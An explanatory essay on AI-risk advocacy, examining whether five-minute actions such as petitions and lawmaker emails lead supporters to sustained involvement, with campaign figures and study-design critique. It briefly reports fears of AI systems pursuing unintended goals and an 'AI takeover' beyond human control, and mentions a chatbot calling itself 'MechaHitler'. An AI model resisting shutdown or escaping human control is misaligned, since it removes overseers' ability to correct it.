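# Five-minute actions on AI risk and whether small commitments lead to larger ones

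## What a five-minute action is, and two predictions about what follows it

A five-minute action is an act of support for a cause that takes a few minutes and little or no money, such as sharing a link, signing a petition, sending a prepared message to a lawmaker or making a small gift. Many kinds of campaigns, including those that warn of the dangers of artificial intelligence, ask newcomers for acts of this size, hoping that some who agree will later give much more. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* page has tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes and points readers to weekly tasks that take five. PauseAI, which wants a global pause in AI development, has a longer list called *Take action* for people who have just learnt of the risk. It includes petitions, emails to politicians, flyers and donations.

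The worry behind these requests is that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, that the systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). At the same event, Paul Christiano, the researcher behind a common method of training AI on people's ratings, spoke of a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. By this he means that AI systems would "call the shots" and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little success as one who took on the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,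 and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility".

A campaign needs more than five-minute actions, because someone has to run the meetings, visit lawmakers and pay the rent. This work takes sustained involvement, which means repeated or demanding participation over months through volunteering, organising, regular giving or a change of career. Many large American advocacy groups are convinced that small requests are a good way to get it, according to the political science site Good Authority.

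Organisers use the term "ladder of engagement" for a series of increasingly demanding requests through which a campaign hopes to lead its supporters. Beautiful Trouble's *Ladder of engagement*, a guide for activists, traces the idea to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation and its popularity to Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. The sample ladder in 350.org's *Increase Your Volunteers’ Involvement*, a training sheet from the climate movement, starts with signing a petition and wearing a button, moves on to writing a letter, attending a rally and facilitating a meeting, and ends with personal sacrifice. In April 2026, PauseAI had its own version in preview, *Get Involved*, with rungs from "I have 5 minutes" to "I want to go all in".

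The conversion rate is the share of people at one step who go on to the next. Beautiful Trouble gives an example from Uganda, where an anti-corruption campaign wanted the government to release relief money it had promised to young people. Organisers held an online training session for 70 people, then invited them to a conference, which 45 attended, a conversion rate of 64 percent. The 45 joined a closed WhatsApp group, took on small tasks there, and in time were holding a weekly "Twitter rally". Some went on to post videos of themselves speaking out against corruption, which was risky. The example shows that people went on to larger actions, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how many would have spoken out anyway.

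### More, or less?

*Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary meeting at which the manager of a blood donation centre is considering handing out ribbons to supporters. Two psychology interns at the meeting have opposing views of what would follow, and both can cite research. One likes the plan, having learnt that people who show support for a cause in public tend to carry on supporting it. The other has read that such people become less likely to do anything further.

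The optimistic intern is predicting a foot-in-the-door effect, in which making a small request first makes people more likely to agree to a large one. One of several possible explanations is that people want to be consistent, so after backing a cause once they find it awkward to refuse it the next time. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a similar "commitment theory", in which an act binds people most when they feel free to refuse it and have no outside reason, such as a payment, for doing it.

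A related idea is self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from what they have freely done. A man who has never thought much about AI signs a petition because a friend sent it, then concludes from having signed that he must care about the issue. When a bigger request arrives, he responds as someone who cares would. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions in the theory. The earlier and later acts should concern the same cause, and the earlier one should take some effort, because an effortless act tells people little about themselves. The second condition is a problem for campaigns, which shorten the first action so that more people will take it. If self-perception is what leads people to larger actions, shortening the first one may weaken that effect.

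New contacts could produce the same rise without any change in how people see themselves. Somebody who signs usually leaves an email address, and somebody who joins a chat server meets volunteers there. Organisers can then send them invitations that other people never get, and on this view the value of a signature depends on that follow-up. The Beautiful Trouble guide uses the maxim "activities attract, relationships retain" and says organisers must bring people up the ladder because deeper engagement does not happen automatically.

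The pessimistic intern can appeal to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to do less good after doing some. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the oldest explanation is that a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably decent, so they can skip the next good deed, or do something slightly bad, without feeling worse than usual. This would harm a campaign if a supporter who signed on Monday felt on Thursday that she had done her part and skipped the next action.

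A separate reason for doing less is that the first action has already satisfied a person's wish to look good to others. Suppose someone shares a post about AI risk partly so that friends will think well of them. Once the friends do, they have one less reason to do something more demanding. Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, found licensing in experiments where other people could see what participants did and almost none where nobody could, so a good part of what psychologists have called licensing may be about reputation.

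Well before that, critics of online campaigning called this danger "slacktivism", from "slacker" and "activism". The word refers to token support that takes the place of more useful action. Token support is a show of support for a cause that takes almost no effort or money, such as wearing a badge or joining an online group. UNICEF made the complaint in a 2013 advertisement that Moussaoui and colleagues quote: "Like us on Facebook, and we will vaccinate zero children against polio." The advertisement then asked for four euros for vaccine. A badge helps a cause only if it leads the wearer or an onlooker to do something else. A five-minute action need not be token support, because it can help directly. An email to a lawmaker may have some effect on the lawmaker whatever its sender does next, and a gift of four euros buys vaccine.

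The two interns disagree most about publicity. If commitment is at work, a public act should bind people more strongly than a private one. If the wish to look good is at work, a public act should satisfy that wish and leave people with less reason to act again. Moussaoui and colleagues also allow that both processes may run at once and cancel out, so an average effect of zero could hide some people whom the small act led to do more and others whom it led to do less. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016), people lean towards consistency when they connect what they did with their values, and towards licensing when they focus on the act itself.

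The experiments so far favour the optimistic prediction, though many found no effect. Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results and found a reliable rise in good behaviour, of a little under half a standard deviation, only in foot-in-the-door studies with a charitable or helpful request. They found reliable licensing only where researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, which is quite different from declining to volunteer. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports replications of a random sample of licensing experiments, in which 72 percent of the findings showed no effect in either direction.

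In management research, "escalation of commitment" means persisting with a failing course, which is different from moving from a small action to a larger one. An example is a firm that keeps paying for a late and over-budget computer system because it has already spent so much on it. Researchers study why people go on after bad news, and money already spent is a large part of the answer. A person who has signed a petition has had no bad news and has spent almost nothing. Moving from a signature to a weekly volunteer shift may be entirely sensible, and the open question is whether the signature had any part in it.

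### Why counting the signers misleads

Checking whether volunteers signed first gives the wrong answer about whether signing leads people to volunteer, even though it is the obvious method. A made-up example shows how large the error can be.

Suppose a campaign has a list of 2,000 people and asks 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to sign a petition. It doesn't contact the other 1,000. Of those asked, 200 sign. Some months later, the campaign counts its volunteers.

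| Group | People | Later volunteer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the request and signed | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Received the request and did not sign | 800 | 5 | 0.625% |
| Everyone who received the request | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Everyone who did not | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

Asking people to sign the petition did not change the number of volunteers, since the group that never saw it also produced 25. But signers are 16 times as likely to volunteer as non-signers (10 divided by 0.625), so a campaign that saw only the top two rows would probably conclude that its petition was causing people to volunteer.

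The top two rows show selection, meaning that people who take a small action were already more likely to take a larger one. The 1,000 people who heard nothing also include about 200 who would have signed if asked, and about 20 of those 200 volunteer. Nobody can identify these 200 because they were never offered a petition. In the other group, the signatures show who such people are, so signing seems to have made them more likely to volunteer, even though they already were.

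Sorting people in this way can be useful. An organiser with time for 200 phone calls who rings the signers will reach 20 of the 25 future volunteers in that group, and if the calls persuade some of the other 180, the petition will have been worthwhile. But those extra volunteers would come from the calls, and they would appear in the third row of the table.

The remedy is comparison by assignment, which means comparing everyone who was asked with everyone who was not, whether or not those asked agreed. In the table, this means comparing the third row with the fourth and ignoring the first two. Because a coin toss formed the groups, keen people are about equally common in both, and any difference beyond chance was caused by the request. If the unasked group had produced 15 volunteers, asking would have added ten, but if it had produced 35, asking would have reduced the number by ten, as the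 slacktivism critics fear. The conversion rate from signing to volunteering would be 10 percent in all of these cases, so we can't use it alone to tell which prediction is right.

The 800 people who did not sign should stay in the comparison with the people who heard nothing. Comparing only the signers with that group, 10 percent against 2.5 percent, would make a petition that had no effect look as if it had quadrupled volunteering. The error is small when nearly everyone agrees to the small request, but large when only a fifth do. Leaving out the refusers could also hide a harm. If people learn about themselves from what they freely do, someone who declines a petition may conclude that the cause is not for them, and a campaign should count that loss too.

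A comparison group that received no initial request also matters for testing the pessimistic prediction. Some studies of slacktivism compare people who showed token support in public with people who did so in private. If the public group then gives less, the public act may have discouraged them, or the private act may have encouraged the others. Moussaoui and colleagues point out that strong evidence would require a comparison with people who had performed no act, and that few studies with such a group have found a fall in giving.

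Comparing groups by assignment dilutes the effect of signing, because most people who receive the request do nothing. If asking had raised the number of volunteers from 25 to 35 in a group of 1,000, that would be one extra volunteer for every 100 people asked, but five for every 100 who signed, provided the request had no effect on those who didn't sign. Small differences in rare outcomes are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 people in each group and a true rate of 2.5 percent in both, the groups will often differ by seven volunteers by chance alone, so a gap of ten is weak evidence that asking worked. A campaign would need roughly 4,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

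Few campaigns have run such a test. The published figures on AI risk campaigns are mostly counts of actions taken, like the Ugandan one, and the evidence about causes comes from experiments in areas such as blood donation, charity and voting. Psychologists can often use much smaller groups because they measure something far more common than months of volunteering, usually whether people agree to one further request minutes or days after the first. Both groups in such an experiment hear the larger request, so any difference between them reflects how the small act changed people's willingness to agree. In a real campaign, the larger request may reach only the people who signed the petition, in which case the petition's effect also includes giving the campaign new people to ask.

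## The weekly tasks and message tools of AI risk campaigns

MicroCommit is a website that gives its users a few small tasks each week, which take about five minutes in total. Torchbearer Community's *Join us* gives examples such as sharing posts about AI, subscribing to newsletters, reading articles by AI safety experts and raising the subject with friends and family. Organisers choose the tasks, so users don't have to follow the news or work out what would help. Someone who spends five minutes on them every week for six months will have given a little over two hours, which is sustained involvement but much less than running a local group requires.

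Torchbearer Community, which built MicroCommit, began in 2025. According to its *Coordination takes a team*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, wanted lawmakers to hear about AI from ordinary citizens as well as technical experts. The group has close ties to ControlAI, which Alfour helped to found and whose US work Leahy directs. ControlAI and PauseAI both send visitors who have five minutes to MicroCommit, so all three organisations use the same site for their smallest commitments.

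Joining Torchbearer itself takes much more. Applicants read its founding principles and a longer document on what members commit to, join its server on the chat platform Discord, post an application and wait, usually for up to five working days. Torchbearer calls membership "a non-trivial commitment" and suggests MicroCommit to people who would rather do less. The suggestion may keep some people involved who would otherwise have left, but it may also give someone who was about to apply an easier way to feel useful, which is what critics of slacktivism fear. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* gives the number of MicroCommit users but not how many of them went on to apply.

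### Messages, menus and signatures

ControlAI's tool for contacting lawmakers asks visitors to select where they live, choose between an email, a letter and a phone call, and then send the message or make the call. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, has a similar tool called *Reach Your Officials About AI*. Visitors enter an address and tick the issues that matter most to them, and the software finds their representatives and drafts an email for them to edit. As soon as they send it, the tool invites them to share it with a ready-made post that includes the words "today I actually did something about it". The two psychology interns would disagree most about this kind of step, which turns a private email into a public act.

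Organisations outside the AI risk field have also begun to offer similar messages. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* has a phone script, supplied by ControlAI, for a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* page has a prepared message to Congress for a different bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lets people sign a letter for the same bill by text message, and 1,893 had done so at one count, 881 of them in the previous week. Many users of these services have probably contacted Congress about other issues before, so if they later do more about AI, their political experience may explain it better than the AI message does.

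PauseAI sorts its requests by how much time a visitor has. The five-minute band contains MicroCommit, social media accounts to follow and several petitions. With an hour, a visitor can write to a representative or talk to a friend about AI, and with a few hours, phone legislators' offices. A day is enough for a protest or a workshop. People with several days can sign up as volunteers and join an introductory call, and those who want to go "all in" can start a local chapter, apply for a stipend or look for a paid job. Visitors don't need to have completed the smaller actions first, so someone with a free Saturday can begin with a protest. Time estimates also differ between campaigns. PauseAI puts writing to a representative in the one-hour band, though it notes that this takes a few minutes, while ControlAI advertises one to three minutes.

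One of the five-minute petitions is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Cheat sheet*, a set of notes from 2026 for people preparing to meet lawmakers, reports more than 136,000 signatures. That total shows how many people agreed to a very small request about AI risk, but not what they did next.

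ControlAI's leaders doubt that signatures achieve much without further work. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour discuss an earlier, shorter statement from 2023, in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say such a statement gets a burst of news coverage that soon fades, and that most lawmakers ControlAI meets have never heard of this one. In their experience, politicians expect people who fear extinction to keep talking about it, so one signature looks "weak and almost fake". They have an interest in this conclusion because they run the kind of sustained campaign they recommend, but they also have more than 300 meetings with lawmakers to draw on.

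They do use signatures, though, as a first step for politicians. At the end of a briefing, ControlAI's staff ask the lawmaker to support a campaign statement publicly. In the UK, 110 had done so by spring 2026. The staff had also begun to count a harder step, and had recorded 21 speeches, articles or other public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers they had briefed. One lawmaker can make several declarations, so 21 out of 110 is not a conversion rate.

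### What ControlAI's supporters have done

Miotti and colleagues also give the most complete public figures on ordinary supporters of an AI risk campaign, but these figures are all counts without a comparison group.

| Group | People | Per 1,000 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Email subscribers | 180,000 | 1,000 |
| Have contacted a lawmaker | 30,000 | 167 |
| Act on one emailed request (about 2%) | 3,600 | 20 |
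| Willing to give five minutes a week | about 2,000 | 11 |
| Came to a pilot event in person | dozens | less than 1 |

The number of people willing to give five minutes a week is about 1.1 percent of the number of subscribers. There is one such person for every 15 who have contacted a lawmaker. If "dozens" means about 50, one person came to an event for every 40 who were willing to give five minutes a week, or for every 3,600 subscribers. Attendance was low partly because the events were pilots and ControlAI, by its own account, lacks the staff to organise its supporters properly. Most subscribers probably had no event nearby.

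The ratios between these groups may not be conversion rates, because the groups may not be nested. Some people who contacted a lawmaker may never have subscribed. Others may have subscribed only afterwards, since Miotti and colleagues describe the request to email or call lawmakers as a way to build a base of supporters to call on again. The 2,000 could also include people who arrived through Torchbearer or PauseAI and have never used ControlAI's message tool.

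The message count is also hard to interpret. Supporters had sent more than 200,000 messages, or nearly seven for each of the 30,000 people. An American has two senators and a representative, so one visit to the tool could produce three messages, and two or three visits would account for the average. It's also possible that a small group writes every month and a much larger group wrote only once.

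The 2 percent figure also doesn't show whether the same people act each time, which is the question that matters most for sustained involvement. At that rate, an email to 180,000 people leads about 3,600 to act. If the same 3,600 respond every time, ControlAI has a dependable core larger than its five-minute group. If each email instead drew a random 2 percent of the whole list, a sixth of subscribers would have acted at least once after nine emails, which happens to match the 30,000, and hardly anyone would have acted more than twice. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. ControlAI could settle the question by publishing how many people have acted on three requests, or on ten.

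The 2 percent who act on each request also matter for ControlAI's plans. Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would let the organisation expand its base to 2 million people within a year, and they assume that the share who act would not fall by a factor of ten. At 2 percent, 40,000 people would act on each email. At 0.2 percent, 4,000 would, hardly more than now. Some fall is likely, because the keenest people tend to join a campaign early.

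Older and newer counts help only a little. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026. By spring the message total had risen by about 40,000, while the number of people was still "30k". ControlAI had probably rounded the number of people or not updated it. If both numbers were exact, earlier senders would have written all the new messages, which would be good evidence of repeated action. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the mailing list had passed 200,000 subscribers by May 2026, with about a quarter in the UK and the rest in the US. ControlAI has since put the number of messages to American officials alone at more than 195,000. Neither source has a newer figure for the people willing to give five minutes a week.

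Torchbearer Community reports smaller numbers for MicroCommit itself, with more than 1,500 users and 8,500 requests "reviewed", or between five and six per user. A user who received three tasks a week could review that many in two weeks. Torchbearer does not define "reviewed", which could include reading a task and deciding not to do it, so the number of completed tasks may be lower. It also lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". ControlAI's total presumably includes these messages, so the two totals should not be added together.

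Neither organisation reports having left anyone unasked, so even perfect records of who did what would lack the most important comparison, between people who received an earlier request and people who did not. ControlAI's list of 180,000 subscribers is large enough for a randomised test. It could ask a random half to email a lawmaker, leave the other half alone for a month, and then invite everyone to give five minutes a week. If about 1.1 percent of the unasked half accepted, or 1,000 people, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise to about 1,125 in the half asked earlier. The test would be much less useful for event attendance. With a baseline of 25 attendees from each half, the earlier request would have to roughly double attendance for the effect to be reliably distinguishable from chance.

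### What a message does even if its sender stops there

Experiments in American state legislatures give better evidence of how messages affect the people who receive them. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire whose supporters emailed randomly chosen legislators. The emails raised support in the key votes by about 20 percentage points. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole found that constituents' phone calls to randomly chosen Michigan legislators raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points. Neither experiment was about whether the people who wrote or called became more active afterwards.

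One reason such messages work may be that lawmakers often don't know what their voters think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of opinion polls in their own districts, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. This is encouraging for AI campaigns because few lawmakers will have a firm idea of what their constituents think of superintelligence.

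The results may not carry over to Congress or the UK Parliament. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents a few thousand people, so a handful of emails on one subject is unusual there. A member of the US House of Representatives has more than 700,000 constituents and staff to process their mail. The state campaigns also asked for a vote on a specific bill, while people who write to lawmakers about AI often ask them to take extinction risk seriously or to support a ban that no legislature is about to vote on. A call supporting the AI Kill Switch Act is closer to what Bergan and Cole tested.

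The evidence on Congress comes mainly from a survey of staff, in which about 70 percent of offices reported that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough for an undecided member to consider taking the requested action. That is a small number for a campaign with tens of thousands of American supporters, if it can find enough of them in one district. But considering an action is much less than taking it, and congressional staff have an obvious reason to describe their offices as responsive. In a 2015 dissertation on how Congress handles its mail, Claire Abernathy tested several factors that might make messages more effective and found mostly no effect.

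The survey's figure was for personalised messages, but most messages to lawmakers are not personalised. By one estimate, as many as 90 percent are templates to which people have only added their names. Staff say they prefer messages that constituents have written themselves, and several studies suggest that lawmakers judge how much an issue matters to people by the effort they put into writing. A shorter form brings in more messages, but each one may then count for less in the lawmaker's office and, if self-perception theory is right, do less to change the sender. Letting people edit the draft, as the Center for AI Safety does, partly solves this problem for those who make the effort.

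The only figures for ControlAI's own emails are estimates by lgonza and a co-author, who think that UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 and that these emails alone persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign the campaign statement. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, or perhaps a few dozen hours of supporters' time at one to three minutes per email. Briefings by ControlAI's staff were far more effective, and about half of the politicians who were not already supporters when briefed signed. Both authors declare a conflict of interest as members of Torchbearer, and their data came from ControlAI. They also counted only direct effects, but an email may have made a politician more willing to accept a briefing, and any resulting signature would be counted under the briefing. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* attributes the organization's support from UK lawmakers partly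 to "thousands of messages from people like you".

### A meeting with an MP in Oxford

PauseAI UK wanted a law making AI companies liable for the damage their models cause. It wrote an open letter to the Prime Minister and a policy briefing, and asked its supporters to write to their Members of Parliament and request a meeting about signing the letter. Michelle Hutchinson had never written to their MP or met them when PauseAI UK made this request. Hutchinson belongs to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and had come to think that the community was neglecting politics.

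The idea sounded daunting to Hutchinson, who would not have known where to start. PauseAI UK's email builder found the right MP, suggested wording for the email and sent it. An organiser answered questions, and the group explained which entrance to use and how such conversations usually go. The MP agreed to the requested day and saw three constituents together. Hutchinson had expected ten minutes, but the meeting lasted 45. The MP was sympathetic about the need for safeguards, though their worries often differed from Hutchinson's. The MP had not yet read the letter and made no promise at the meeting, but later signed it.

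This shows that a supporter with no experience of lobbying can get a long meeting with an MP, and that good preparation by a campaign can make it much easier. The order of events makes it plausible that the meeting produced the signature, but doesn't prove it. The case is also weak evidence for the ladder, because the request for a meeting was there from the start. The email was the means of arranging the meeting, not an earlier step that made Hutchinson more committed. Hutchinson was also already worried about AI and used to giving time and money to causes, so this may be a case of selection. An organiser could reasonably conclude that some supporters don't need the smaller steps.

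### A conditional promise to march

Another campaign asks new supporters for a large but conditional commitment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on advanced AI for more than two decades, wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Its *Thanks for getting involved* asks new supporters first to contact their representatives and then to pledge to march in Washington. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge.

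*Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the designer of the pledge page, argues that it isn't obvious small protests achieve anything or are worth the effort, but that 100,000 people in Washington would be hard to ignore. Someone in California might fly there for a march of that size but not for one of 300 people, and nobody can know in advance which it will be. The threshold removes that risk, because people who pledge travel only if enough others have promised to come.

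Signing the pledge takes about a minute, but it differs from a small foot-in-the-door request because people are agreeing to the large act itself. The pledge could succeed without changing anyone's attitude, by showing people who are already willing to march how many others there are. It could also fill up with people who are not very willing. Someone who thinks that 100,000 is out of reach can pledge as token support, without ever expecting to buy a plane ticket.

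There is also an argument for smaller marches. If 90,000 people pledge, the rule means that no march takes place. A march of 10,000 might make the news and lead to one of 15,000, and each march would let people meet other supporters and take on more work. The pledge's designers are betting that one very large march is worth more than several that grow.

MIRI's page doesn't show a running total beside the pledge, so visitors can't tell how close the march is to its target. The target is more than three times the number of people who had contacted a lawmaker through ControlAI by spring 2026. It is also nearly three quarters of the number of signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, which doesn't commit signatories to travel.

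## Forwarding guides, articles and videos

Many of the small tasks that AI risk campaigns set involve forwarding something, usually an article, a career guide or a video. Forwarding a link could make both the sender and the recipient more involved. Nearly all the evidence is about recipients, and much of it comes from 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that publishes a free career guide and gives one-to-one career advice. Since early 2025 it has focused mostly on helping people work on the risks of advanced AI.

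### How people say they got involved

In 2020 Open Phil, a large funder of AI safety work, surveyed people who were doing, or might go on to do, work to protect the long-run future, which includes AI safety. Respondents described in their own words how they had first come across such ideas. In 79 of 217 accounts, or 36 percent, someone they knew played a part. The staff member who sorted the answers listed "personal contact" as the source only if that person had contributed a lot. If a friend had only recommended a book, the source was listed as the book. This rule lowered the figure by about ten percentage points, which suggests that roughly 20 of the 217 first came across the ideas through something like a forwarded link.

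Half of these respondents were 20 or younger when they first encountered the ideas, and Open Phil's advisers noticed them two to four years later on average. A campaign that followed up with recipients after a month would have missed nearly all of this.

The EA Survey covers the wider effective altruism community, in which AI safety is one cause among several. In 2024, 18 percent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16 percent from 80,000 Hours and 13 percent from a book, article or blog post. These categories overlap, since a friend may recommend 80,000 Hours. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, of 92 people who had first heard through 80,000 Hours and explained how, 17 percent came through a personal contact, such as a friend who sent them a link. Another 23 percent had been searching for something like "careers that do the most good".

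The survey also asks what was important for getting involved. In 2024, 59 percent of respondents named 80,000 Hours, more than named anything else, according to the organisation's review of its own work (80,000 Hours, 2025). Personal contact with people in the community came second, at 45 percent. But highly engaged people, such as those who work for an effective altruist organisation or go to the community's conferences, answered differently from other respondents.

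| Important for getting involved | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 56% | 62% |
| Personal contact | 27% | 61% |
| A local or university group | 19% | 41% |
| A book | 18% | 36% |
| A podcast | 17% | 23% |

The two groups credit 80,000 Hours almost equally often, but personal contact is more than twice as common among the highly engaged. Perhaps a guide gets people interested and friends in the community keep them involved, which would fit Beautiful Trouble's maxim about relationships. But people who go to conferences and take jobs in the field also meet more of its members, so their engagement may have come before the contacts.

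### Why these surveys overstate a guide's effect

A survey of people in the field can show what share of them came through a forwarded link, but not how often a forwarded link brings someone into the field, which is what a campaign needs to know. Suppose 20 people work on AI safety because a friend sent them an article. That is one in 100 if friends sent 2,000 such articles, and one in 100,000 if they sent 2 million. The survey results would be the same either way, because the survey doesn't reach people who ignored the article or who read it and stayed in their usual jobs. Nonlinear's *how to become an ai safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with people who succeeded, warns readers about this survivorship bias.

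The way an organisation recruits respondents can make the bias worse. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61 percent of respondents said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource. But 80,000 Hours had advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and on its website, and its team leads had written personally to people their programmes had helped. Most respondents (also 61 percent) had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours.

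The EA Survey has a milder form of this problem. Nearly a fifth of the 2024 respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours falls from 16 to 12 percent, and the share who call it important for getting involved falls from 59 to 53 percent. 80,000 Hours stays at the top of the list either way.

People also forget how they found a guide or website. Many of the respondents who told Open Phil that they had started with the 80,000 Hours website didn't explain how they had found it, and some couldn't remember. A guide that takes hours to read is easier to recall years later than the two-line message it came with. Surveys may therefore overstate the influence of guides and understate that of the people who forward them.

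People can't observe what they would have done without the guide, even if they remember everything perfectly. In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users to be "brutally honest" about whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and 66 of 205 (32 percent) said yes. Staff then read what people had planned before and after, excluded five responses and called the results preliminary. Comparing plans can show that a person changed direction, but some of the 66 might have found the same career through a different website.

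BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, has a more informative figure from its 2022 alignment course. It looked up what the 342 participants were doing and sent them a survey in January 2024. Only 18 had been working on AI safety when they joined, and 123 were now doing so more or less full-time. After comparing participants' survey answers with the career plans in their applications, BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been in the field without the course.

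That is about one in five of the people who entered the field, and one in 17 of everyone on the course. The estimate is BlueDot's own and had no comparison group, but it is so low that BlueDot is unlikely to have inflated it to look good. BlueDot Impact relied entirely on word of mouth at the start of 2023, so many of these participants had probably heard about the course from someone they knew. The fraction could be lower for an article, because an article influences people much less than a course does. It could also be higher, because an article may reach people with no plans to work on AI, while most people who apply for a course on AI alignment are already moving towards such work.

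MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, also notes limits to its 2025 survey of 123 former fellows. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' opinions of how the fellowship helped them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

### Books, subscribers and jobs

80,000 Hours gave away nearly 123,000 books between 2022 and 2024, the largest giveaway for which figures are available. The review includes only the number of copies, not how many people read them or did anything afterwards, so it doesn't show what effect the free books had. The organisation has continued the programme.

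Its other figures for 2024 show how much the numbers shrink between a glance at a website and a new job.

| 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Website visits | 6,610,707 |
| Net increase in newsletter subscribers | 134,003 |
| Applications for career advice | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 1,317 |
| People known to have found a position through the job board | 142 |

There were about 47,000 visits for each known position. The number of people per position is probably lower, because one person can visit many times and 80,000 Hours thinks it may hear of only a third of the positions. The positions span several cause areas and include volunteer projects and grants. Fewer people have calls than apply because 80,000 Hours turns most applicants away, not because they lose interest.

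80,000 Hours' experience with advertising shows why sign-ups are a poor measure of later involvement. In the two and a half years to mid-2025, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Newsletter subscribers doubled from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, while the hours people spent on the website grew by less than a third. An internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting the most promising people as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted, and it cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million.

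The 2023 relaunch of the career guide had similar early success. Newsletter sign-ups more than tripled in the first month. Some of those readers may have changed careers since, but the review doesn't cover that. A link from a friend may work better than an advertisement, because friends know who is likely to be interested. 80,000 Hours' figures don't separately count people who came through a friend's link.

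### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson ran a small experiment on how short articles about AI risk affect their readers. Of the 100 American participants, 20 were Wilson's friends and relatives and 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text summarised experts' worries and another explained how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

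Afterwards, 79 percent said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 percent who were "much more concerned". About 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that changing public opinion this way is very feasible.

The design can't support such a firm conclusion. Everyone read something about AI risk, so there was no control group that read about an unrelated topic. Wilson also didn't measure participants' concern beforehand. Instead, they judged for themselves how much the text had changed them, moments after finishing it, and the purpose of the question was easy to guess. Wilson's friends, or people Wilson was paying, might well have reported a little more concern out of politeness.

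Wilson also cites an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 as evidence that the material had a moderate impact on concern. But in this analysis *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It doesn't measure the difference between reading and not reading. If all four had raised concern by the same large amount, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the texts could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.179), although the story about gradual loss of control had the highest average.

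The pilot measured no behaviour, so it can't show whether anyone signed a petition, wrote to a lawmaker or even mentioned AI to a friend. A researcher could test this by giving half the participants an unrelated article instead, then showing everyone a link for contacting a lawmaker. If 2 percent of the unrelated-article group used the link, a test with about 1,140 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 4 percent. At the $1.57 that Wilson paid per Prolific participant, that would cost about $3,600. But the result would apply to people paid to read the text, while most people who get a link from a friend are free to leave it unopened.

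### Views, minutes and emails

In 2025, 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel about AI called AI in Context. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build AI systems that people can't control. The team had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December it had 8.9 million, totaling 1.4 million hours of watching, and had brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. The second, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views.

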